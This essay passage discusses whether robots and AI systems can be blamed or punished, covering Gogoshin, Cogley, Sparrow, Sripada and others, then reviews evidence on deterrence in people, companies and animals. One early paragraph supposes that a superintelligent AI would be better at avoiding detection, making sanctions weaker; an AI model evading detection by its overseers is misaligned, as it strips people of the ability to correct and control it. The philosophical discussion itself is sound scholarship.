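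A person needs only to be sensitive to approval and disapproval to take part in such a practice. A robot would not have to feel anything, because its designers could make it responsive in some other way. Gogoshin suggests a simple reinforcement learning system in which people's negative reactions make the robot less likely to repeat what it did. On this view, a robot that can reliably follow the moral rules of its surroundings is morally responsible, and so belongs to the moral community as Strawson understood it.

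Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity needed for responsibility, even though others treat them as responsible. If the same is true of machines, a car that keeps cutting across crossings is not responsible. This is an odd result, because that is the car people most want to correct. Gogoshin can reply that blame might train the car until it becomes responsible, much as parents train children.

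Daniel Tigard reaches a similar conclusion by dividing responsibility into parts. According to Gogoshin, he adopts David Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, which concerns an agent's character, answerability, which concerns its judgements about reasons, and accountability, which concerns its regard for others. A system that lacks regard for others might still be responsible in one of the other two ways. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard says he is looking for general mechanisms for holding diverse objects responsible, and admits that this responsibility will differ from the robust kind people ascribe to one another. *Find the Gap* objects that he gives no clear account of what justifies these practices, and turns to McGeer and Vargas for one.

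Tigard also says, citing Nick Bostrom's discussion of using incentives to control AI, that sanctions are less likely to work against a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. One reason might be that such a system would be better at avoiding detection, so only a much heavier sanction would deter it.

### Machine guilt and Sparrow's dilemma

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley defends punishing robots. He considers future military robots that can tell soldiers from civilians and decide for themselves whether to attack. Such robots will sometimes make mistakes, so they will need something that prompts them to correct their picture of the world. Cogley calls this *machine guilt*. A robot has it if it can represent that it acted wrongly and how seriously, and if these representations change how it rates its options.

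When people are criticized, guilt can help lead them to rethink a choice. Machine guilt does the same without pain. Cogley thinks that engineers could leave out the sensors and mechanisms that pain depends on in animals. He adds that, even in people, the sensory side of pain can occur without its unpleasantness, so a robot might monitor damage to its parts without minding it. It doesn't matter to him whether the result deserves the name "guilt".

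Cogley developed the idea in reply to Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow asks readers to imagine an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow thinks justice to the enemy requires someone to accept responsibility for the deaths, but he finds no one suitable. The programmers may have taken every reasonable precaution and warned of the risk. The commanding officer's orders did not determine the attack, because the aircraft chose its own target.

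The remaining candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. Sparrow allows that it might have desires, which people could frustrate by confining or destroying it. But this would count as punishment only if it made the machine suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, so that they would feel they had done something terrible if the machine turned out to be innocent. If the machine cannot suffer like that, nobody can punish it, and sending it to war is unjust. If it can, sending it to war endangers a being that matters morally, even though the purpose of using robots was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

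Cogley rejects both halves of the dilemma. He argues that robots that feel no pain and have few aims of their own would have little or no moral status, so an army could send them to war without wronging them. He also thinks people could punish them in every way that matters. He concedes that the word "punishment" may imply harm, so he writes "punishment*" for the same acts without the harm, such as disabling or destroying a robot to condemn what it did. If people must feel the pain of guilt to learn from punishment, and robots can learn without it, then punishing* robots has the same benefit and is less morally objectionable. Some people may still feel that something is missing because the robot does not suffer. Cogley takes that as a reason to re-examine why they want to punish human beings.

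His reply is convincing when the aim is to prevent further wrongs, although some of his examples fit that aim better than others. A destroyed robot can't learn, so its destruction can teach only other robots, which Cogley thinks engineers should design to learn from the punishment of people and of one another. The reply is less convincing about what the enemy is owed. When an army imprisons a pilot, he loses years that matter to him, and this is part of how the army shows that it takes the deaths seriously. A machine with no stake in its own future has nothing comparable to lose, so the soldiers' families might see little difference between punishing* the aircraft and scrapping a faulty missile.

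### The case that blaming robots is a mistake

In *Robots to Blame?* (2020), Dina Babushkina argues that blaming robots fails to meet the rational constraints on blame and on related responses such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. She also argues that blaming robots is morally wrong in itself.

The charge that blaming machines is irrational has force because, as Strawson observed, resentment responds to ill will or disregard. Resenting a hailstorm for ruining the harvest is therefore a mistake. Blame also invites a response. The person blamed can feel guilty, apologise and make amends, and the victim can forgive. Gogoshin reports that Babushkina thinks robots lack the psychological capacities for these exchanges, since they can neither feel guilt nor be forgiven. Gogoshin concedes that blaming robots would create a "blame vacuum" and could lead to scapegoating.

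Gogoshin replies that this vacuum already exists between people. Someone with an addiction, a mental disorder or little money may be unable to give a victim the satisfaction the victim seeks through blame. Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would help wrongdoers make amends or do it for them, and suggests that these could work for robots too. A fund that compensated the woman at the crossing, for example, might well help her, but it would do so whether or not anyone blamed the car.

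The claim that blaming robots is wrong in itself needs a reason that does not depend on the consequences. One possible reason is that a person who has been wronged is entitled to an answer from someone who can give one. Offering her a machine to blame fails to take that entitlement seriously, even if she accepts this and is satisfied. This argument supports limiting what companies and officials may say to victims, but it is less clear that a pedestrian who swears at a car wrongs anybody.

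Another objection is that the usefulness of blaming machines is the wrong kind of reason to blame them. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi is known for her work on this kind of problem, which also arose over the scapegoated dishwasher. Cokelet discussed Altehenger and Menges's argument and counter-arguments to it with her in *Should We Blame AI?*, an August 2024 episode of the podcast Ethical Theory Review. On this view, protest, signalling and the other benefits of blame may give people a reason to act as if they blamed the car. But really blaming it involves thinking that it showed them disregard, and the benefits of blame are no evidence that it did.

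Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, accept much of this. They say that blaming something that isn't blameworthy may be justified overall but is still unfitting, just as it is unfitting to be amused by a joke that isn't funny. They therefore try to show that some AI systems are blameworthy in the attributability sense, meaning it is fitting to judge them badly for what their conduct shows about them.

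Altehenger and colleagues' main example is a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit and has learned that driving fast earns him the most money. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis can't drive around him, stopping or turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so he drives over him. His indifference is enough to make him blameworthy, even though he doesn't hate the man. Altehenger and colleagues argue that the conduct of some AI systems can show a similar lack of good will.

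An opponent will reply that Travis is indifferent because he could have cared about the man and did not, whereas a machine that cannot care about anyone is no more indifferent to the man than the road is. Altehenger and colleagues explain good and ill will in terms of desires, so on their account, whether a machine has good or ill will depends on whether it has desires and which ones. Anyone who thinks that caring requires feeling will not accept this account.

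They also defend a more limited kind of blame than the kind Babushkina argues against. It involves thinking badly of the machine and disapproving of it, without anger or resentment, and without implying that it deserves punishment. For example, it could be fitting to think of the car as ruthless but irrational to resent it.

### An agent that cannot learn different ends

In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that no agent with a reinforcement learning architecture can be truly responsible for what it does. The reward function determines what such an agent seeks for its own sake, and a designer or biology supplies that function in advance. The agent learns how much reward each action is likely to bring in the long run, and comes to choose the actions likely to bring the most.

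Sripada's example is an agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes. It may end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads to the cheese. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no errors, it will always choose the cheese. Likewise, an agent whose reward function ranks something bad above something good cannot knowingly and competently choose the good option.

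It also can't learn to rank them differently. Learning needs a standard that separates success from failure, and this agent's standard is its reward function. The agent can learn from experience that it took a poor route to the cheese, but not that cheese was the wrong thing to want, because it scores every experience by how much cheese it gets. Sripada thinks machine learning generally works this way, with a fixed objective that makes learning possible and so isn't itself learned. He concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not responsible for the bad things it does.

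He considers several ways to avoid this problem. Putting the agent in a larger, more complicated world doesn't change its reward function. Making its choices random only makes it less predictable. Designers could add a higher-order reward function that selects among lower ones, but then the higher one is fixed.

A more promising idea is to give the agent an abstract aim, such as doing whatever morality requires, and the ability to work out what that is. The agent might begin by deceiving others when doing so benefits it, ask whether everyone could act on that principle, and abandon it after concluding that they could not. Sripada answers that another agent might start with the aim of doing whatever its selfish interests require. That agent could follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion, but the conclusion would not motivate it.

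Sripada also discusses an analogy with Bayesian learning, in which people revise their degrees of belief as evidence comes in. Two people who start with different beliefs will tend to agree eventually, given enough evidence, provided that neither starts out certain. The analogy suggests that agents' aims might converge in the same way. Sripada replies that degrees of belief correspond to the agent's estimates of how much reward its actions will bring, which do improve with learning. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which a Bayesian scores beliefs, and evidence doesn't revise that standard.

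Sripada thinks humans may also be reinforcement learners, though he calls this an open empirical question. If they are, his argument implies that they are not truly responsible either. The argument gives a reason to treat machines differently from people only if people are not reinforcement learners. It also does little to weaken the forward-looking case for blame, which does not depend on agents having chosen their own ends.

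A reinforcement learner is in fact a good candidate for deterrence. Suppose that the car's reward function counts only seconds, and that cutting across a crossing saves 8. Angry pedestrians begin to stand in front of offending cars and hold them up for 60 seconds, and they manage this one time in five. Using the earlier condition for when a wrong pays, the expected gain from cutting across is

0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 60 = −5.6 seconds.

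With enough experience, the car will learn to wait, although its only goal is still speed. If the pedestrians manage to delay it only one time in ten, cutting across saves an expected 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 60 = 1.2 seconds, and the car will go back to doing it. Penalties can change the means that such an agent chooses, but a shout that doesn't delay it has no effect.

Reform is harder, though Sripada's own account allows for some. He accepts that the reward function may only provide a basis from which an agent develops attachments to particular things. A child who innately enjoys athletic displays and the company of his father and friends may become a fan of the Detroit Lions, and then find the team's victories rewarding. A machine that formed attachments in a similar way might become attached to the safety of pedestrians, if its designers had given it a suitable basis. The designers can also replace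 the reward function and retrain the machine, but the machine will not then have revised its own ends.

The argument also needs care with language models. The reward function is used only during training, and the finished model may pursue something other than what that function rewarded.

### Correcting, informing and punishing

Much of what these philosophers propose would change a machine without its understanding why. Whether that counts as blame depends partly on which event one means. A woman who shouts at a self-driving car at a crossing is blaming it, even if the car has no microphone. An engineer who later rewrites the car's priorities is correcting it, and he could have made the same change after reading a neutral accident report. If blame is a message to the wrongdoer, the woman's message never reached the car, although it did some good by prompting the engineer to make the change.

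On Gogoshin's account, such correction is hard to dismiss as unrelated to human blame, since parents and friends also rely on the sting of blame. But humans can usually also judge whether criticism is fair. A cook whose colleagues blame him for throwing out bad fish may feel hurt and still conclude that they are wrong. A machine that only becomes less likely to do whatever people complain about cannot reach that conclusion. One could test for this ability by blaming a system unjustly and giving it the facts that show the blame is unjust. Cogley's robot has at least some of what it would need to pass, because its guilt depends on representing an act as wrong and not merely as unpopular.

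Cogley ends by questioning his own proposal. He asks why engineers should build a robot that learns from punishment when they could build one that revises its representations as soon as someone tells it that it has done wrong. He says the choice depends on how attached people are to a practice that resembles human punishment. If the only aim is to correct the robot, informing it is better, because it is quicker and leaves the robot in working order.

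But information about wrongdoing changes an agent's behavior only if the agent already counts wrongness against an action. Sripada's selfish agent could believe everything its critics said and carry on as before. A threat might stop it if it expected to be caught and the sanction would take away something it wanted. Even then, designers with access to its reward function would do better to change the function than to keep threatening the agent. Threatening a machine directly therefore makes most sense for outsiders, such as the pedestrians in front of the car, who cannot reprogram it and may not be able to get its maker to do so.

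Punishment* might still serve the public role Cogley gives it, which is to show an enemy that the deaths matter. This could work even if the robot learns nothing, but only if the enemy sees the punishment* as more than a gesture. A public inquiry, compensation or a commander who accepts responsibility might show this better.

### Machines that sanctions could hurt

Altehenger and Menges, like Cogley, rely on the assumption that blame and punishment would not hurt a machine. Altehenger and Menges use it to answer the objection that it is unfair to blame something that isn't blameworthy. People object to undeserved blame largely because it harms the person blamed, and Altehenger and Menges think this concern no longer applies if the target cannot be harmed. If designers built a machine that suffered when blamed, the concern would return, and people would have to show that the machine deserved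 to suffer or that the benefits justified hurting it.

Deterrence gives designers no reason to build a machine that can suffer. The car in the example responds to lost seconds, and its calculation does not require the loss to be painful. Suffering would be useful mainly to people who want retribution or who will not accept a sanction as sincere unless it hurts.

Designers might also create suffering without intending to. Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, points to the close connection between reinforcement learning algorithms and reward learning in animal brains. He thinks current algorithms already matter morally to some degree, though probably less than insects do, because their consciousness and emotional experience seem very limited. He is concerned about the vast number of such computations that industry, video games and research may run in future.

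If Tomasik is right, it matters whether a sanction works as a threat or as a training signal. At its most effective, a credible threat never has to be carried out, whereas training by penalty requires imposing the penalty repeatedly. Developers could often avoid negative scores by adding the same amount to the score at every step, which leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged in a task with a fixed number of steps. For example, a car that scores 1 for waiting and 0 for cutting across has the same best strategy as one that scores 0 and −1. This would be an easy precaution if the negative scores themselves hurt, but a learner that has come to expect 1 might mind getting 0 just as much as a negative score.

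## Evidence on blame and punishment among people, companies and animals

Many arguments for and against blame depend on what people do after a threat or a rebuke. Dennett assumes that the prospect of penalties deters most people, while Waller and Pickard expect blame to make things worse. Researchers have tested claims like these on convicts, students, parents, nurses, companies and dogs. Their results show how well sanctions work on agents that can respond to them, and so provide a standard for judging machines.

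### Certainty and severity

Nagin concludes from several reviews of the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. This differs from Becker's version of the condition for when a wrong pays, *g* − *qF* > 0, in which an offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about the product of *q* and *F*. Doubling the chance of detection should then deter him exactly as much as doubling the sentence.

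He singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, and three of them found no effect from harsher penalties. Project Exile, a programme in Richmond, Virginia, sent gun offenders with felony records to federal courts, where sentences were much longer than under state law. Raphael and Ludwig compared Richmond's gun homicides with those of similar cities and found no apparent deterrent effect. Lee and McCrary used crime histories from Florida to test whether offending drops at age 18, when the adult courts take over, and found only a tiny, statistically insignificant drop. Hjalmarsson found that young American men raised their estimates of the risk of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they came under the adult courts, but she found no convincing evidence that they offended less.

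The other two studies did find an effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group with two strikes, though the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines, and found that the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive. Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns, so that adding years to an already long sentence matters very little, even though the prospect of a few days in jail matters a good deal.

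The evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime comes mostly from policing. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, changed less. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols at some of the city's crime hot spots, and calls about crime there fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks that police deter mainly as sentinels, whose presence discourages people from committing crimes. He finds little evidence that arresting people after a crime deters others.

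A Danish reform made it possible to measure how offenders respond to a higher risk of getting caught. Until May 2005, the police could add suspects to the national DNA database only for the most serious crimes, and only if a particular investigation needed the profile. The reform let them add anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charged offenders added to the database rose from 4% in May to almost 40% in October. In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø treated whether someone was charged before or after the reform as effectively random. They estimate that registration reduced reoffending in the following year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%, and that the effect lasted at least three years.

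Registration also helps the police catch people who reoffend, so crime records understate the deterrent effect. DNA analysis takes weeks, so Anker and colleagues looked separately at charges that followed an offence too quickly for a database match to have helped. This let them estimate that a 1% rise in the chance of detection reduces crime by about 2.7% over three years. The result is close to a pure case of specific deterrence, because registration raised offenders' chance of being caught without lengthening anyone's sentence. Registered offenders were also more likely to find work or enrol in education, so the threat of detection may keep some people out of trouble long enough to gain other reasons to avoid crime.

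Certainty may matter so much more than severity because, as Nagin suggests, arrest brings informal penalties, such as the censure of family and friends and the loss of a job, whatever sentence follows. If these penalties amount to *S*, the expected penalty for a crime is *q*(*F* + *S*). When *q* is 0.1, *F* is 2 and *S* is 6, the expected penalty is 0.8. Doubling the sentence, *F*, raises it to only 1.0, while doubling the chance of arrest, *q*, raises it to 1.6. For an agent with no friends, job or reputation to lose, *S* is zero and the two changes are equivalent again.

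Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, think it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters crime. They argue that most studies examine the certainty of punishment by itself, although every punishment also has some severity and some delay, and the three interact. A longer sentence may have no effect when few offenders get caught but a considerable one when most do. *Crime and punishment in times of pandemics* reports that people mostly respond more to the probability of punishment than to the size of penalties, but cites recent causal studies in which penalties did have a significant deterrent effect.

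The evidence that speed of punishment deters is weaker. A 2024 NSI review of research on perceived risk ranks speed behind certainty and ahead of severity. Judge Steven Alm's Project HOPE in Hawaii combined speed and certainty by punishing every probation violation with an immediate but short jail term. *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* (2024) acknowledges that later evaluations produced negative evidence. Nagin adds that speed has no clear effect even in theory, because a rational person may prefer to get an unpleasant punishment over with.

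A threat also has to reach the people it is meant to deter. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police called youth gangs to meetings and told them that any serious violence would lead to every available legal penalty against the whole gang. *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control* (2018), a systematic review of such programmes, concludes that they noticeably reduce crime. Nagin is more cautious, because evaluators of one celebrated programme later replaced their large early estimates with modest ones. It is also hard to tell which measures worked when a programme combines so many.

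### What prison does to the people who serve time

Being punished has a much poorer record of deterring people than the threat of punishment does. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) combined 981 estimates from 116 studies comparing people sent to prison, jail or juvenile detention with people given probation or another community sanction. The average correlation between custody and reoffending was 0.079. If 46% of the people on probation reoffended, a correlation of that size would mean that 54% of those in custody did.

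Courts tend to imprison people who were already more likely to reoffend, which explains at least part of the gap in reoffending. In natural experiments, where something close to chance decides who goes to prison, the average correlation between custody and reoffending was about zero. Petrich and colleagues found no conditions under which custody reduced reoffending. They compared custody with milder sanctions, so their finding doesn't show that prison has no effect compared with doing nothing.

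In *Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions*, Jordan, Karger and Neal (2022) studied 70,581 felony cases from Chicago, where the courts assigned cases to judges at random. In borderline cases, prison led to large and lasting reductions in new charges among first offenders. Among repeat offenders, it reduced crime only while they were locked up (incapacitation). The grant-maker Coefficient Giving reviewed a group of studies in which people committed more crime after their release, which cancelled out even that benefit over time.

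One explanation, mentioned in the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, is that prisoners learn from one another how to commit crimes. People in prison also lose jobs and relationships, so they have less to lose next time, which may lower *S* in the formula above. The threat of a sanction can therefore deter people even if receiving it does little to stop them from offending again.

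### Punishment between equals

Most blame comes from other people rather than courts. Economists study it with the *public goods game*, which researchers have since also given to language models. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who gave nothing. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, compared with 20 if everyone contributes nothing.

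Fehr and Gächter recruited 112 students in Zurich, who played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with punishment. In that version, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. One punishment point cost the punisher one token and took 10% of the target's earnings for the round. Ten points cost 30 tokens and took all of the target's earnings for the round.

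In some sessions the computer reshuffled the groups every round, so punishers could not expect to benefit if their targets behaved better later. A purely selfish player would therefore never punish, and other selfish players would know this and contribute nothing. The students punished anyway, and they punished more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below their own. When punishment was possible, they contributed 58% of their tokens on average, two to four times as much as when it was not. Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero.

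Fehr and Gaechter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2003) traces this willingness to punish to negative emotions towards people who don't cooperate. This fits Strawson's view that blaming practices express human nature as well as exploit it. The students' anger made free-riding expensive, even though they weren't carrying out a plan to improve anybody.

People sometimes punish others who contribute as much as they do or more, which Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) call *antisocial punishment*. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, they ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates from 16 groups around the world. Players stayed with the same three partners for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. In Boston and Melbourne, players almost exclusively punished those who had given less than they had. In Muscat and Athens, many also punished those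 who had given as much or more. Average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of players' tokens across the groups.

Revenge partly explains antisocial punishment. Across the 16 groups, people who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. The players could not see who had punished them, but they could reasonably suspect the high contributors. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

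Herrmann and colleagues also measured how much more people contributed after others punished them for giving too little. The increase was smaller in groups with more antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.87), and in some groups punishment did not improve cooperation. This is what we would expect from the earlier argument about scapegoats. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people in some groups may have felt less ashamed when others punished them. They cite evidence that expressions of disapproval can make low contributors give more even when they lose no money.

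Even well-aimed punishment costs both sides money. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by varying 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and the cost of punishing. They collected 147,618 decisions from 7,100 online participants in 360 conditions. In their main set of experiments, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money. But it lowered *efficiency* from 0.71 to 0.63, where efficiency measures the group's total earnings on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody contributes everything).

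Results varied widely around these averages, with punishment raising efficiency by 43% in some settings and cutting it by 44% in others. The best predictor of its effect was whether players could talk to one another in a chat window, and the benefit of a longer game also depended on communication. Alsobay and colleagues do not establish exactly why talking matters. One plausible reason is that players who can talk can explain what they expect, so those who are fined understand why and fewer fines are needed.

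### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known case of a sanction that backfired comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten centres for 20 weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four served as a comparison.

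Within a few weeks, the number of late parents had almost doubled in the centres with fines, while it barely changed in the others. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

The economists' condition can accommodate this result if the fine replaced a stronger deterrent. Suppose a late parent feels guilty about keeping the teacher waiting and would pay 20 shekels to avoid that feeling. If the fine makes her think she is buying the teacher's extra time, she loses the guilt and pays only 10 shekels, so she has less reason to be on time. Gneezy and Rustichini also consider that parents may not have known what the centre might do if they were often late, and learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was quite mild. Either explanation can account for why parents kept coming late after the fine was removed,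 since they do not easily forget that something has a price or that a centre is lenient.

The fine was small, much less than a parking ticket, and a large one might well have kept parents punctual. The study covered only ten centres in one city, so it shows that a sanction can weaken the moral reason it was supposed to support, but not how often this happens. Drivers have less of a moral reason to pay for parking, so a parking fine has less to weaken.

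### Guilt, shame and meeting the victim

Forward-looking theorists such as Fricker hope that blame will lead to remorse, and the psychologist June Tangney has studied whether such feelings keep people from reoffending. She and her colleagues distinguish guilt, which is about a bad act, from shame, which is about being a bad person. People who feel guilty tend to want to confess or make amends, while those who feel ashamed tend to want to hide and may defend themselves by blaming others.

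In *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez measured proneness to guilt and shame in 476 inmates soon after they entered jail, and interviewed 332 of them a year after their release. Inmates who were more prone to guilt reoffended less. Proneness to shame had no overall relationship with reoffending because it had two opposite effects. It was associated with more reoffending among inmates who blamed others for their troubles, and with less among those who did not.

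The finding supports part of Waller's complaint about "blame and shame" and part of Fricker's hope for remorse. But Tangney and her colleagues measured inmates' lasting dispositions. They did not blame some inmates and not others, so their results cannot show that making a particular person feel guilty would change that person's behavior.

Restorative justice conferences come closer to a test. An offender meets the victim, usually with supporters on both sides and a trained facilitator, to discuss what happened, whom it harmed and how the offender could repair the damage. *Restorative Justice Conferencing* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten randomised trials with 1,879 offenders. Some trials used a conference instead of ordinary prosecution, and others used both.

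Over the following two years, offenders assigned to conferences committed fewer further crimes on average than those in the comparison groups. The difference was modest, at about 0.16 of a standard deviation. If both groups followed a bell curve, the average offender in the conference group would have done better than about 56% of the comparison group. Still, the reviewers calculated that the British conferences saved several times what they cost. Victims were also more satisfied.

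It is unclear from the trials which part of a conference produces the effect. Offenders may feel remorse when they hear what they did to somebody, but they also receive more attention and a chance to explain themselves. The results apply only to cases in which people were willing to meet, and offenders who refuse to face their victims may be the ones who would not feel remorse.

### Protecting people who report their errors

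Fear of blame can stop people from reporting mistakes, as Waller's example of Toyota suggested. A pilot who misreads an altitude and corrects the mistake in time may be the only one who knows about it. If reported errors are punished, reporting this one raises the pilot's chance of being caught from almost zero to certainty. The threat of punishment then deters reports at least as much as it deters errors, and it may not deter errors at all, because people don't choose to make them.

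American aviation authorities responded to this problem in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

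In 2001 Denmark passed a law that kept aviation incident reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Air traffic controllers had previously filed about 15 reports a year. In the first year under the new system, they filed more than 900.

Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to tell how much blame-free reporting contributed, because aircraft, training and navigation also improved and no one has randomly assigned some airlines to a blame-free system. The best-supported conclusion is that protecting people from blame leads them to report more. Whether those reports prevent accidents depends on what organisations do with them.

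Hospitals face the same difficulty in measuring results. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units and found higher recorded rates in units with better leadership and teamwork, the opposite of what she expected. She attributed this to nurses in those units feeling safer admitting mistakes, while nurses in more punitive units hid them. A low recorded error rate can therefore reflect fear of punishment rather than careful work.

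Errors can go unreported even where a reporting system exists. In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In many of the missed cases, staff had not thought the event needed reporting, so fear of blame was only one of several obstacles.

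These schemes still allow blame. Safety specialists use the term *just culture* for an arrangement that protects people who make honest mistakes but punishes recklessness and deliberate violations. This division follows from the theory of deterrence, since a threat can change only what someone chooses to do. Protection makes sense when an error was unintended and others can learn from it, but less so when the wrongdoer knowingly took a risk for gain.

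### Who answers when a company pays

Companies have no feelings, but they can lose money, and regulators have long fined them. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 58 studies of efforts to prevent corporate crime. Single measures, including punitive sanctions, had mixed results. Only combinations, such as inspections together with penalties and advice, consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals within them.

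Many studies of companies are hard to interpret because regulators inspect the worst ones most often. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* by using inspections that California's workplace safety agency had assigned at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for inspection. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had a 9.4% fall in injury rates and a 26% fall in the cost of injuries. Inspections can lead to fines, but inspectors also point out hazards, so the reduction may be due partly to deterrence and partly to advice.

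Publicity also affects companies. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a certain amount, usually 40,000 dollars. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) compared workplaces near employers just above and just below that threshold. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimates that the agency would need 210 additional inspections for the same improvement. This is general deterrence among companies, although the neighbours may have feared the bad publicity, the penalty itself, or both.

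A company responds only if somebody inside it does something differently. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, a manager decides whether to pay for safety, and a supervisor decides whether to stop an unsafe job. Suppose that skipping a safety check saves the company 100,000 dollars, that the chance of detection is 0.2, and that the fine is 1 million. The company's expected result is

0.8 × 100,000 − 0.2 × 1,000,000 = −120,000 dollars,

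so the wrong doesn't pay. But suppose that the manager receives a bonus of 10,000 dollars for the saving, loses it if caught, and suffers no other penalty. His expected gain is 8,000 dollars, and he will skip the check. To deter him, the company or the law would have to threaten him with a personal cost of more than 40,000 dollars.

Some researchers therefore study the people who do the work. *How legal awareness shapes developers' data compliance behavior* applies deterrence theory to software developers who handle personal data. Under that theory, deterrence depends on how likely the developer thinks detection is and how much she thinks she would lose. A fine on the company changes neither estimate unless managers tell her about it or put pressure on her in response.

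The division of labour also gives companies an advantage over individual offenders. A company can hire a compliance officer, change its bonuses or dismiss a reckless manager, and these changes can outlast the people who made them. A company that makes such changes only to avoid fines still meets the definition of reform if the changes remain in place when enforcement weakens.

### Animals and the missing idea of blame

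Psychologists use *punishment* in a thinner sense for cases like Campbell's chop-stealing dog, to mean any consequence of an act that makes the act less frequent. Azrin and Holz's chapter *Punishment* (1966) reviewed experiments in which pigeons and other animals received electric shocks for responses that also earned food. The shocks suppressed the response best when they were strong from the start, came immediately and followed every response. Animals that received weak shocks first, and stronger ones gradually, often kept responding at shock levels that would otherwise have stopped them. Shocks also worked better when the animal had another way to get the food. Once the shocks ended, the old behaviour often returned.

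Timing matters because the animal has to connect the consequence with the right act. In *Some Effects of Delay of Punishment on Resistance to Temptation in Dogs*, Solomon, Turner and Lessac (1968) let hungry puppies choose between meat and dry food. When a puppy went for the meat, an experimenter swatted it with a rolled-up newspaper, either at once, after 5 seconds or after 15 seconds. All the puppies learned to leave the meat alone while the experimenter was there.

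Then the experimenter left them alone with the meat and only a little dry food. The puppies that had been swatted after 15 seconds avoided the meat for a few minutes, those swatted after 5 seconds for about eight days, and those swatted immediately for about two weeks. A plausible explanation is that a puppy swatted at once came to fear approaching the meat, while a puppy swatted later had already begun to eat and came to fear what happened afterwards.

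The experiment shows a problem with trying to distinguish deterrence from reform by watching what an agent does when nobody can punish it. The puppies punished without delay would have passed that test for two weeks, although they had no idea that taking the meat was wrong. A lasting aversion can look like a change of values until it wears off or the agent faces a situation that its training did not cover.

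Consistency matters because each time a dog steals a chop without punishment, the chop rewards the theft. If the owner catches the dog only one time in ten, the dog learns from the other nine thefts to keep stealing. People often learn to keep speeding in the same way, but words can link a punishment to a much earlier act for them. A man sent to prison for a burglary he committed last year understands what the sentence is for because the judge can tell him. An owner who comes home and scolds a dog for a theft committed that morning can't explain the scolding to the dog.

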